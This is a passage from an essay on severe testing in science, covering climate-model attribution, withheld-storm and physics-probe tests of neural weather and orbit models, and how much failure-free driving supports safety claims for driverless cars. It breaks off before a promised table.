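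Leaving out a cause can distort the result just as much. Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere. If it produced 0.8 degrees of the cooling in the example, the multiplier for greenhouse gases falls from 0.9 to 0.61, and the severity of the claim "more than half" drops to 0.83. Researchers therefore need to include ozone as a separate cause. Timing helps them distinguish its effect from that of greenhouse gases, because the chemicals that destroy ozone peaked in the 1990s while carbon dioxide kept rising.

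The IPCC estimated in 2021 that the Earth's average surface temperature had risen by about 1.1°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s. It estimated that greenhouse gases contributed 1.0 to 2.0°C of warming, partly offset by up to 0.8°C of cooling from aerosols and other human influences. Natural causes such as the Sun and volcanoes contributed between −0.1 and 0.1°C, and internal variability between −0.2 and 0.2°C. The evidence that people caused most of the warming is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact greenhouse contribution, which is hard to separate from aerosol cooling.

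### Does varied evidence do the same job?

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has defended a different standard since 2009. She argues that several kinds of evidence can together confirm a climate model even if none is decisive. One is a good fit to many features of the climate, such as temperature, rainfall and winds. Another is separate support for a model's parts, for example from measurements of clouds. A third is agreement between models that treat greenhouse gases the same way but represent other processes differently. If each of these models has its own empirical support and they all reproduce the warming, she counts this as confirmation of their shared treatment of greenhouse gases.

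Separate evidence for each part of a model is valuable under either standard. Scientists can compare a model's calculation of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat with laboratory measurements, and this would reveal a mistake in the calculation no matter how the model's clouds had been tuned. A long list of good fits is harder to assess. If rainfall, winds and sea temperatures all depend on one tuned cloud formula, checking all three gives fewer chances to find a mistake than three independent tests would.

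In 2013, Katzav returned to the subject and examined, from Mayo's perspective, the IPCC's 2007 claim that human emissions of greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since 1950. He argued that the case shows limits to what varied evidence can establish. It is useful to combine the two standards by asking which errors each new kind of evidence could reveal that the earlier kinds would have missed. Lloyd's argument from agreement helps address possible errors about clouds or oceans, because the models treat these differently. To detect a mistake that all the models share in their treatment of greenhouse gases, scientists have to rely on the laboratory evidence.

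### Can scientists trace an error to one part of a model?

Scientists can check for errors one at a time only if they can tell the errors apart. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that scientists cannot do this with climate models, which would make these models an especially bad case of Duhem's problem.

Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that nobody can assess the merits of each part of a climate model independently, and they gave three reasons. The parts interact continually during a run, so the model's output is not a sum of separate results. Modellers also add kludges, which are improvised fixes that improve the current version of the model but may have no deeper justification. Later parts then come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which makes the earlier parts difficult to replace.

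Their evidence came from projects that compare many models. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, 31 groups ran their models with the same sea temperatures. The organisers hoped to trace the models' strengths and weaknesses to particular components, but they conceded in their review of the project that many errors remained unexplained.

O'Loughlin thinks the size of the project may explain this as well as the complexity of the models does. The 31 models differed in many ways, and no one knew how all of them worked. In 1979, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling": anyone studying cause and effect should change only one thing at a time. James Hansen's group at NASA could largely follow this rule in 1983, when it compared two versions of its own model, but a project comparing models from 31 groups could not.

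Some of the project's participants still diagnosed errors. Peter Gleckler and colleagues reported in 1995 how much heat the oceans would have to carry in 15 of the models. The project had fixed the sea temperatures, so the team worked this out from the heat entering and leaving the sea surface. If the sea around Antarctica loses heat every year without getting colder, currents must be bringing heat from the north. Some models implied instead that the oceans carried heat northwards across much of the Southern Hemisphere.

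The team suspected clouds, because an earlier comparison had found that models disagreed considerably about how clouds affect radiation. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If clouds let in 10 watts per square metre too much over 100 million square kilometres of ocean, the ocean absorbs an extra million billion watts. Currents that should carry half that amount south would then have to carry the same amount north.

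Gleckler's team calculated the effect of clouds, in both the models and observations, as the difference between the radiation at the top of the atmosphere and what it would be under clear skies. In both cases, this effect was correlated with the heat entering the sea, as the team expected from the energy budget. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with the observed ones and recalculated the flow of heat, it no longer went the wrong way in the Southern Hemisphere.

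The last step tested this explanation, because the substitution could have left the flow going the wrong way. The result is good evidence that cloud errors were large enough to cause the reversal. It is weaker evidence that nothing else contributed, since correcting the clouds might also compensate for a mistake elsewhere. It also does not identify the faulty formula in each of the 15 models, because errors in simulated humidity could have caused the errors in clouds.

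Another study from the project shows why a diagnosis needs a test. Sengupta and Boyle examined the four models that had started from the same code. Three of them shared a formula for rising moist air. The formula did not dominate their behaviour or give them similar errors, though one might have expected it to. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to matter more.

Scientists can go further with a single model by looking for the cause of an error. When the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado gave its model new emissions data, the simulated surface became too warm. Its scientists ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main cause was how aerosols affected its simulated clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg could still ask whether the clouds caused half the error or all of it. O'Loughlin replies that if this question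 is enough to reject a diagnosis, no evidence could count against their view.

Scientists may be unable to say what percentage of a climate model's error comes from each part, even when they know which repair works. For example, a model might be 0.6 degrees too warm. Replacing its cloud formula removes 0.2 degrees of the error, replacing its aerosol data removes 0.1, and replacing both removes all 0.6. The remaining 0.3 degrees disappears only when both are replaced, and no further run will divide it between the two.

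O'Loughlin suggests that modellers keep an "error repertoire", a record of past errors, their causes and how people found them. He adapts the idea from Mayo's 1996 book and would begin with three or four models and involve their developers. Giovanni Pitari and colleagues worked on this scale in 2014. They compared four models of the ozone layer and traced a difference in ozone loss to the one model that left out reactions on airborne particles. O'Loughlin also wants modellers to write down which errors they expect before they see the output. Someone who explains a bias afterwards can usually find a component to blame, but a prediction that a particular vegetation formula will cause a particular bias can turn out to be wrong.

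## Learned models of weather and planetary motion: withheld extremes and probes for physical laws

A climate modeller who suspects that a cloud formula is wrong can replace it and run the model again, but a neural weather model contains no such formula. It is a network with millions of adjustable numbers, which its developers tune on past weather until the network can use the state of the atmosphere at one moment to predict its state some hours later with good accuracy. The best of these networks match or beat physics-based forecasts on common measures of accuracy, but accuracy can be a weak test of whether they have captured how the atmosphere works.

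### What a good score supports

Developers usually score a network on data that they kept out of its training. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, examine what such a score can support. The score is an average error over n test cases:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's prediction for case i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The score is a good estimate of the error on further cases of the same kind if the test data are independent of the network, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. For example, if a network gets 500 of 10,000 test cases wrong, the claim that its error rate is at most 5.5% passes with a severity of about 0.99.

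Claims that go further need more support. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which image-recognition programs competed for years. When researchers built a new test set by the original method, the programs scored about 11% to 14% lower, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are better evidence of which program is best than of how often it will be wrong on other photographs.

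A claim about a network's mechanism is stronger still. By condition S-2, a good score supports it only if networks with the wrong mechanism would probably score worse, and sometimes they would not. Johannes Kepler found that a planet pulled only by the Sun moves in an ellipse, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force. One network might predict the planet's next position by calculating the force, and another by continuing the ellipse. Both would get perfect scores on held-out orbits of this kind, so the claim that a network calculates forces has a severity of zero. Testing on more such orbits would not raise the severity, but adding a heavy second planet would, because it would pull the first one off its ellipse and the network that continues the ellipse would predict the wrong position.

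### Withholding the strongest storms

Meteorologists call an extreme event a gray swan if it is physically possible but missing from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead and uses each prediction as the input for the next. The data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather based on observations and a physics-based model.

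Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. The team removed from the training data every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which excludes roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5. It then tested the network on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that fell below 970 hPa, which is roughly Category 5 in ERA5. For comparison, it prepared four other training sets and trained five networks on each of the five sets, 25 in all, from different random starting values.

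| Version | Removed from training | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Rand | A random 25% of the data, but no strong storms | About as good as Full |
| noTC | All moments with strong tropical storms (also 25%) | Far too weak |
| noWP | Only those with strong storms in the Western Pacific | Much better than noTC there, but mostly worse than Full |
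| noNA | Only those with strong storms in the North Atlantic | Much better than noTC there, but worse than Full |

The first claim tested was that FourCastNet can learn from weak storms how strong ones develop. The rival hypothesis was that it only reproduces intensities it has already seen. If so, its forecast pressures should stop falling near 988 hPa, and a test on 20 much stronger storms would almost certainly reveal this.

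The noTC forecasts did stall. When started a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, they strengthened it for about a day but barely took it below 980 hPa. When the storm was already stronger than that at the start, they weakened it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the Full and Rand forecasts fell below 970 hPa, while every noTC forecast stayed above 980 hPa. A forecaster relying on noTC would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

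The controls exclude several other explanations. Rand did well with equally little data, so the size of the training set was not the problem. A single unlucky training run cannot explain the failure either, because all five noTC networks failed. If at least half of such runs produced a network that could forecast these storms, all five would fail at most 3% of the time, so the claim that most runs fail passes with a severity of 0.97. The noTC data also included many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. This is probably because those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour.

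Removing storms from only one ocean tested a second claim, that FourCastNet can apply what it learned in one region to another. The rival explanation was that it learns each region separately, which is possible because its inputs implicitly reveal the location. If so, noWP should have failed in the Western Pacific just as noTC did. Instead it predicted that every test storm would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. However, it matched Full on only three of 13 storms, so the claim that it does as well as if it had seen strong storms there did not pass. A follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, applies the same idea to Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

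Sun and colleagues also provide direct evidence that ordinary scores are a weak test, because nobody could have discovered noTC's defect from them. Full, Rand and noTC had similar accuracy for global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. Full and noTC were comparable even on the tracks of the strongest storms.

Good forecasts of strong storms do not show that a network has captured their physics either. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds in a tropical cyclone approximately obey the gradient-wind balance:

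$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

The left side is the inward push from pressure, expressed through gravity g and the height Z of a constant-pressure surface at distance r from the centre. The right side is the outward effect of the circling wind V and the Earth's rotation f. The storms in ERA5 obey this balance, but the forecasts from both Full and noTC break it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. Training on strong storms greatly improved the forecasts but did not make their winds and pressures noticeably more consistent with each other.

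The study's main limit is that it tested only one network, a fairly old one. Its team expects newer networks to fail in the same way because they learn similarly, but checking this directly would mean retraining them without strong storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer networks, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational networks improved on Europe's physics-based forecasts by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. This is good evidence that their cyclone forecasts are not worse than their global scores suggest. It is much weaker evidence about storms stronger than any in the training data, because that data, ERA5, contains many very strong storms that nobody had removed.

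The worry extends beyond FourCastNet. In 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models do. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

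### Disturbing the starting state

Withholding data requires retraining the network. It takes less computation to disturb the input of a trained network in a way whose consequences physicists already understand. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four such experiments on Pangu-Weather, starting from average conditions instead of a particular day's weather. When they added steady heating in the tropics, the network produced the wind and pressure pattern that theory predicts, along with waves spreading towards the poles. A small area of low pressure grew into an Atlantic hurricane if it started deeper than about 5 hPa, but not if they removed the moisture from the air.

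Four experiments tested whether the network had encoded the dynamics of the atmosphere or only matched patterns. The experiments did not resemble its training data, so a network that only matched patterns would probably have gone wrong in at least one of them. Nobody can say exactly how likely that was, because the pattern-matching hypothesis does not predict any particular wrong answer. The network behaved realistically in all four experiments, but it could still make many other errors.

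In the same year, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that the neural networks lack the **butterfly effect**. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very fast, and the smaller they are, the faster they grow at first. This limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the networks, small disturbances grow slowly, at a rate that does not depend on their size. This difference is so large that the comparison was very likely to detect it. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, say that newer models with very different designs, including GenCast, NeuralGCM and Aurora, also lack the effect.

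Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict *past* weather from present weather. Friction and mixing erase differences between states of the atmosphere, so small errors grow rapidly when physicists run their equations backwards. Yet a network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future, so it cannot have fully reproduced the atmosphere's irreversibility.

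They trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast motions. To test this, they used the Lorenz 96 equations, a simplified system in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, and trained 12 networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. The network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast those variables well, had no butterfly effect and could predict the past. The network trained on everything showed rapid error growth, much like the real system, but it failed to predict the past and its forecasts were about seven times worse.

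A similar trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the step shrinks from 24 hours to one, small disturbances grow more like they do in a physics-based model, but forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The one-hour version runs 24 times for each day of forecast, so errors added at each step may account for part of the loss. The Lorenz experiments are better evidence because adding the fast variables changed how errors grew even when the time step stayed the same.

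Held-out accuracy can therefore fall as a network becomes more like the system it represents, so a developer who picks the best-scoring network may pick the less faithful one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, because a network that learns the average effect of small motions, without their rapid error growth, may forecast better. They also warn that disagreement with a physics-based model does not by itself prove a network wrong.

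Two newer designs address this warning. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) finds the disturbances that grow fastest in a network called FuXi and puts them into WRF, a physics-based model. If a quirk of the network caused the growth, the disturbances would probably not grow the same way in WRF. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) starts networks from many nearly identical states and compares the results with a reference solution of the equations the networks are meant to solve, so there is less doubt about the right answer.

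### Probing for Newton's law

Planetary motion is an even clearer case, because the correct law can be written in one line. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. But the simulations ignored the pull between planets, so every orbit was an ellipse, and a model could have reached this score with either Kepler's method or Newton's.

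Their alternative was an **inductive-bias probe**. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when a few examples fit many. If the transformer represents orbits by the quantities in Newton's theory, it should easily learn something new that depends on those quantities. The probe works as follows:

1. The researchers choose the quantities that determine what happens next under the theory, which together are the *state*. For Newton these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
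2. They make up 100 small tasks. Each has 100 examples, labelled with a number calculated from the state by a randomly chosen formula.
3. They train a separate copy of the transformer on each task, a step called fine-tuning.
4. They give every copy the same new orbits and record its answers.
5. They check whether orbits with similar states get similar answers, and orbits with different states get different ones.
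6. They repeat the procedure with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state, to find out how well the tasks can be done.

When there are only finitely many states and the answers are yes or no, two numbers summarise the fifth step:

$$R=\Pr(\text{same answer}\mid\text{same state})\qquad D=1-\Pr(\text{same answer}\mid\text{different states})$$

A network that always answers yes has a perfect R of 1 but a D of 0, so both numbers are necessary.

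The experiment tested the claim that the transformer generalises from Newton's quantities against the rival explanation that it uses shortcuts that work only for predicting positions. Such shortcuts would be very unlikely to match the oracle across 100 random tasks, so matching it would have been strong evidence that the transformer uses Newton's quantities. The transformer failed the test, often giving similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with similar states.

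Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(e^m₂)), which does not depend on distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

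Experiments with the board game Othello suggested what networks learn instead. Networks trained on records of games almost always predicted legal moves, but the probe showed that they tended to treat different positions as the same when those positions allowed the same next moves. A network can predict a legal move without distinguishing such positions, so the original training did little to make it distinguish them.

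### Can the probe fail for reasons of its own?

The claim that a network *lacks* Newton's law also needs a severe test. This requires knowing how often the probe would give a negative result for a network that does calculate forces. The oracle shows that a learner given the true state can do the tasks, but it is not a transformer and was not fine-tuned after training on an earlier task. A better control would be a transformer known to calculate forces and fine-tuned in the same way, much as physicists add artificial signals to gravitational-wave data to test whether their methods detect them.

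The choice of task also matters, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit when the Sun is far heavier. The transformer therefore could not have worked out the planets' masses from most of its training data, although the force depends on them. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, but it still failed, with a formula in which the force falls off exponentially with distance. The missing masses therefore probably do not fully explain the failure.

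The paper's evidence that probe scores predict usefulness is less convincing. It reports that networks with better scores did better on new Othello tasks, such as judging which player has more pieces, but it gives the size of the correlations without the sign. Its tables imply correlations of −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 between accuracy on three such tasks and the combined score R/(1 − D), so networks with higher scores tended to do worse. One reason is that a network with no earlier training on the game can get a high D by giving erratic answers. For the transformer, earlier training on the game lowered D from 0.84 to 0.62, while its accuracy at judging who has more pieces rose from 75% to 96%. The results on forces, which do not depend on this combined score, are the stronger part of the study.

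Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept the failure but attribute it to details of the design. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols instead of an ordinary number, and had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, and a network needs the distance between two bodies to calculate the force between them. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that errors would not build up, the transformer fitted ellipses as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, they found Newton's forces in its internal representations.

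This is good evidence against the broad claim that transformers cannot learn Newton's law from orbits. It doesn't change the finding about the original network. It also leaves open how a network would find a law that its designers did not already know, because Liu and colleagues shortened the network's memory knowing that Newton's law needs only the current and previous positions. Researchers can read a force from a network's internal activity, but the network may not use that force, so the best next step would be to run the inductive-bias probe on these new networks.

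### Is accurate prediction enough?

A forecaster may reasonably not care whether a network obeys gradient-wind balance. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a network used by the US National Hurricane Center that has issued live forecasts since June 2025. Its track forecasts gain more than a day of lead time over those of the best global models, so its four-day forecast, for example, is about as good as their three-day one. Its intensity forecasts beat those of a specialised regional model. Live forecasts severely test the claim that the network predicts current storms well, because nobody can train a network on weather that has not happened yet.

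The objection is right as long as new cases resemble the tested ones. When they don't, the user is extrapolating, and knowing the mechanism is only one way to justify that. Withholding the strongest storms from training tests the extrapolation directly, even if nobody knows how the network works. A hurricane centre that wants to know whether its network can forecast a record-breaking storm could commission that test now. Researchers who use networks to simulate the climate decades ahead need such tests more, since they cannot wait for the outcomes. They could train a network on output from a physics-based climate model with the warmest decades removed, then check its predictions for those decades.

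## Rare failures: how much failure-free driving a safety claim needs

Sun and colleagues could test a weather network on 20 violent storms, but the worst failures of a driverless car or an aircraft's flight software are so rare that none may occur during a test. If a car drives a million miles without killing anyone, the severity of that test depends on how often a more dangerous car would have done the same.

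### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability of failing on every trial, the trials are independent, and it completes n of them without a failure. The claim is that its failure rate is below p. A worse fit with this claim would be one or more failures. As at the water plant, the calculation uses the false case that is hardest to detect, which here is a rate of exactly p:

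$$\text{SEV}(\text{rate}<p)=1-(1-p)^n$$

For a severity of 0.95, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05, which gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After only 1/p trials, the severity is 0.63.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same calculation to software that flags AI-written text. An auditor needs 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm to show that the software wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000. Several documents by one author may not count as independent trials, because a writing style that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another.

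### Cars and aircraft

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could show that its injury rate is below that of human drivers after 3.9 million injury-free miles, which would take two months.

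A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. If its death rate is half the human rate, it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered fleets that do have fatal crashes. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it is safer, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

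Aircraft need even more testing. To support a target of one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one computer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, 10,000 copies of the software running at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

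### After one failure

If there have been k failures, a worse fit with the claim is more than k, so the formula becomes

$$\text{SEV}(\text{rate}<p)=1-\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

One death in 275 million miles lowers the severity of the claim "safer than human drivers" from 0.95 to 0.80. To get back to 0.95, the fleet must reach a total of 435 million miles without another death. With two deaths, the required total is 578 million miles.

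These figures assume that the company chose the distance in advance. If it planned to stop at 275 million miles and continues only because someone died, it is using optional stopping. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing at 275 million miles. It has another 2.6% chance of passing after the extension, with one death in the first 275 million miles and none in the next 160 million. The whole procedure therefore has a severity of about 0.92. If engineers find and repair the fault that caused the death, the earlier miles were driven by a different vehicle.

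### The Bayesian calculation

A Bayesian with a uniform prior, who regards every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gets almost the same answer. After n trials without failure, the posterior probability that the rate is below p is

$$P(\text{rate}<p\mid\text{no failures})=1-(1-p)^{n+1}$$

This differs from the severity by one trial, or one mile in 275 million. Despite that agreement, the prior isn't sensible. Under it, a car that kills someone every other mile is as plausible as a safe one, and "safer than human drivers" has a prior probability of about one in 100 million.

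Developers usually test a self-driving car on a track and in simulation before putting it on the road, and they may add a simple backup system that can stop it safely. Someone who already thinks the car is probably very safe will need fewer failure-free miles to accept a safety claim, but how many depends on the exact shape of their prior, which is hard to justify.

### The worst prior an assessor would allow

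**Conservative Bayesian inference** lets an assessor avoid choosing a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs he or she is prepared to defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed the method over many years.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to the figures from *Driving to Safety*. Their assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers and assumes nothing about the other 10%. The assessor then tests the claim that the car is safer than human drivers by any margin, requiring a posterior probability of 0.95.

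The worst prior puts the 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer, which is the least impressive car consistent with the assessor's belief. It puts the other 10% on a car just as deadly as human drivers. A much deadlier car would soon give itself away, so this one is the hardest bad car to detect. The severity formula uses the same boundary for the same reason. If θ is the assessor's confidence, ε the rate for the excellent car and p the human rate, then after n miles without a death

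$$P(\text{safer}\mid\text{no deaths})=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With θ = 0.9, the posterior reaches 0.95 after 69 million miles. The table shows how the answer depends on θ:

| Prior confidence in an excellent car | Miles without a death for a posterior of 0.95 | Severity of that test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 0.95 |
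| 0.9 | 69 million | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | None | 0 |

In the third row, a car as deadly as human drivers would pass the road test 47% of the time. The driving raised the assessor's confidence from a prior of 0.90 to 0.95.

With θ = 0.9, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, far more than the 435 million that severity requires. The assessor has not said how good the excellent car might be, so the worst prior now makes it almost perfect, in which case a death would be nearly impossible. Zhao and colleagues limit this by assuming that no car can have a death rate below one in a million billion miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. If this floor were one in 100 billion, the requirement would be about 710 million miles. After a death, the assessor therefore also has to defend the choice of floor, which made no difference before.

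The method also applies to a new city or a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than the old version needed.

Being conservative is hard because the worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another. An assessor who reuses the worst prior from one question to predict the expected death rate, for example, can be too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records with missing details can also make an assessor too optimistic. If a log counts a safety monitor's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor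 may trust the monitor too much even after trying to allow for the missing detail.

### Can anyone test the prior?

The 90% confidence needs its own evidence. Road testing cannot provide it, because showing directly that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles of driving without a death.

Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be sound. The usefulness of this base rate depends on how closely the old systems resemble the new one. The zero-failure formula applies here too. To show with severity 0.95 that more than 90% of such systems are sound, an assessor needs 29 of them, all sound. Someone must also have established that each of the 29 was sound, which again requires billions of miles.

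The car's design is a more promising source of evidence. Suppose its main driving system makes a potentially fatal mistake once every million miles, and a simple backup fails to correct one such mistake in 10,000. Together they would cause one death every 10 billion miles, roughly 100 times fewer than human drivers. Testers could check the first figure with three million miles of driving and the second with 30,000 staged mistakes, so both can be severely tested.

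But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the backup handles the main system's real mistakes as well as it handles the staged ones. Thick fog, for example, could make both systems fail at once. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that tested a similar assumption, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

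If two programs fail together once in ten million hours on average, a century of testing has a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. The claim that they fail together less often than that would then pass with a severity of only 0.08. So testers may be least able to check the assumption that most supports the prior.

The backup should still count, because a car with a well-tested backup deserves more trust than one without it, and a calculation that uses only road miles leaves out this difference. An assessor should report the severity of the road test alongside the posterior and list the tests behind θ, so that readers can see when a 0.95 comes mostly from an untested assumption of independence.

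### Shorter tests and what they assume

**Accelerated testing** runs a system faster than it would run in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program receiving one input a month could complete their test in 16 days, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Flight-control software receives at least ten inputs a second, so testers have little waiting time to remove. They also need a reliable way to check each answer, and checking can take longer than running the program.

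For cars, the equivalent is simulation. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had simulated over 10 billion miles by 2020, 36 times the 275 million. Simulated miles are equivalent to real ones only if the simulator produces fatal situations as often as real roads do and the car responds to them in the same way. If the simulator leaves out a kind of accident, the test has zero severity for that accident, however many miles are simulated.

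**Importance sampling** saves time by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur, then giving each failure less weight to compensate:

$$\text{failure rate}\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{fail}(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in case i and 0 otherwise, f is how often the case occurs on real roads, and q is how often the tester simulates it. Suppose fatal crashes happen only when another car swerves in front, and this happens once in a million miles. A car that fails in 1.09% of these swerves is then as deadly as human drivers, so 275 simulated swerves without a failure give as much evidence of safety as 275 million failure-free miles. But if drivers swerve ten times as often as the tester thinks, the lowest death rate that the test can rule out is ten times higher. The test also doesn't measure deaths from other causes.

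**Subset simulation** breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events and estimates the probability of each, given the one before. A one-in-a-million failure might consist of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, and estimating those takes thousands of runs instead of millions. Experts usually choose the steps, although *SCARCE* (2026) proposes a way to learn them from data. Either way, the estimate will be too low if the system can also fail by a route that skips the chosen steps.

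Near misses and minor crashes provide more data than deaths, but using them to estimate the death rate assumes that their ratio to deaths is stable. For human drivers, there are about 71 reported injuries for each death. A driverless fleet could avoid most low-speed collisions, and so cut injuries by 80%, without preventing the rare high-speed crashes that kill people.

Extrapolating from a trend is risky for a similar reason. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A line fitted to the data reaches their target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take an estimated 340,000 years, so nobody could check whether the trend continued. Zhao and colleagues likewise reject safety claims that extrapolate from how often human drivers have to take over. Developers could halve that rate by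 fixing harmless hesitations without fixing any deadly mistakes.

### What driverless cars have shown

Kalra and Paddock expected injury claims to become testable long before claims about deaths, and this has happened. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's first 7.14 million miles without a human driver, up to October 2023, with human driving in the same cities. Waymo had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Over the full distance, Waymo had about 3 injury crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have about 20. If the human rate is treated as exact, the claim that Waymo's rate was less than half the human rate passes with a severity of 0.99.

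A later study, which Waymo says was accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo (2026) extends the comparison to more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries.

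Waymo's published city totals added up to about 271 million miles by the end of June. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The claim that Waymo has at least 85% fewer such crashes passes with a severity of about 0.97, if the estimate for human drivers is accurate.

Deaths are a different matter. These summary figures combine them with serious injuries, so the reduction of 95% says little about deaths alone. At the national rate in *Driving to Safety*, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. The next table shows how strongly 271 million miles would support "a lower death rate than human drivers" for different numbers of deaths:

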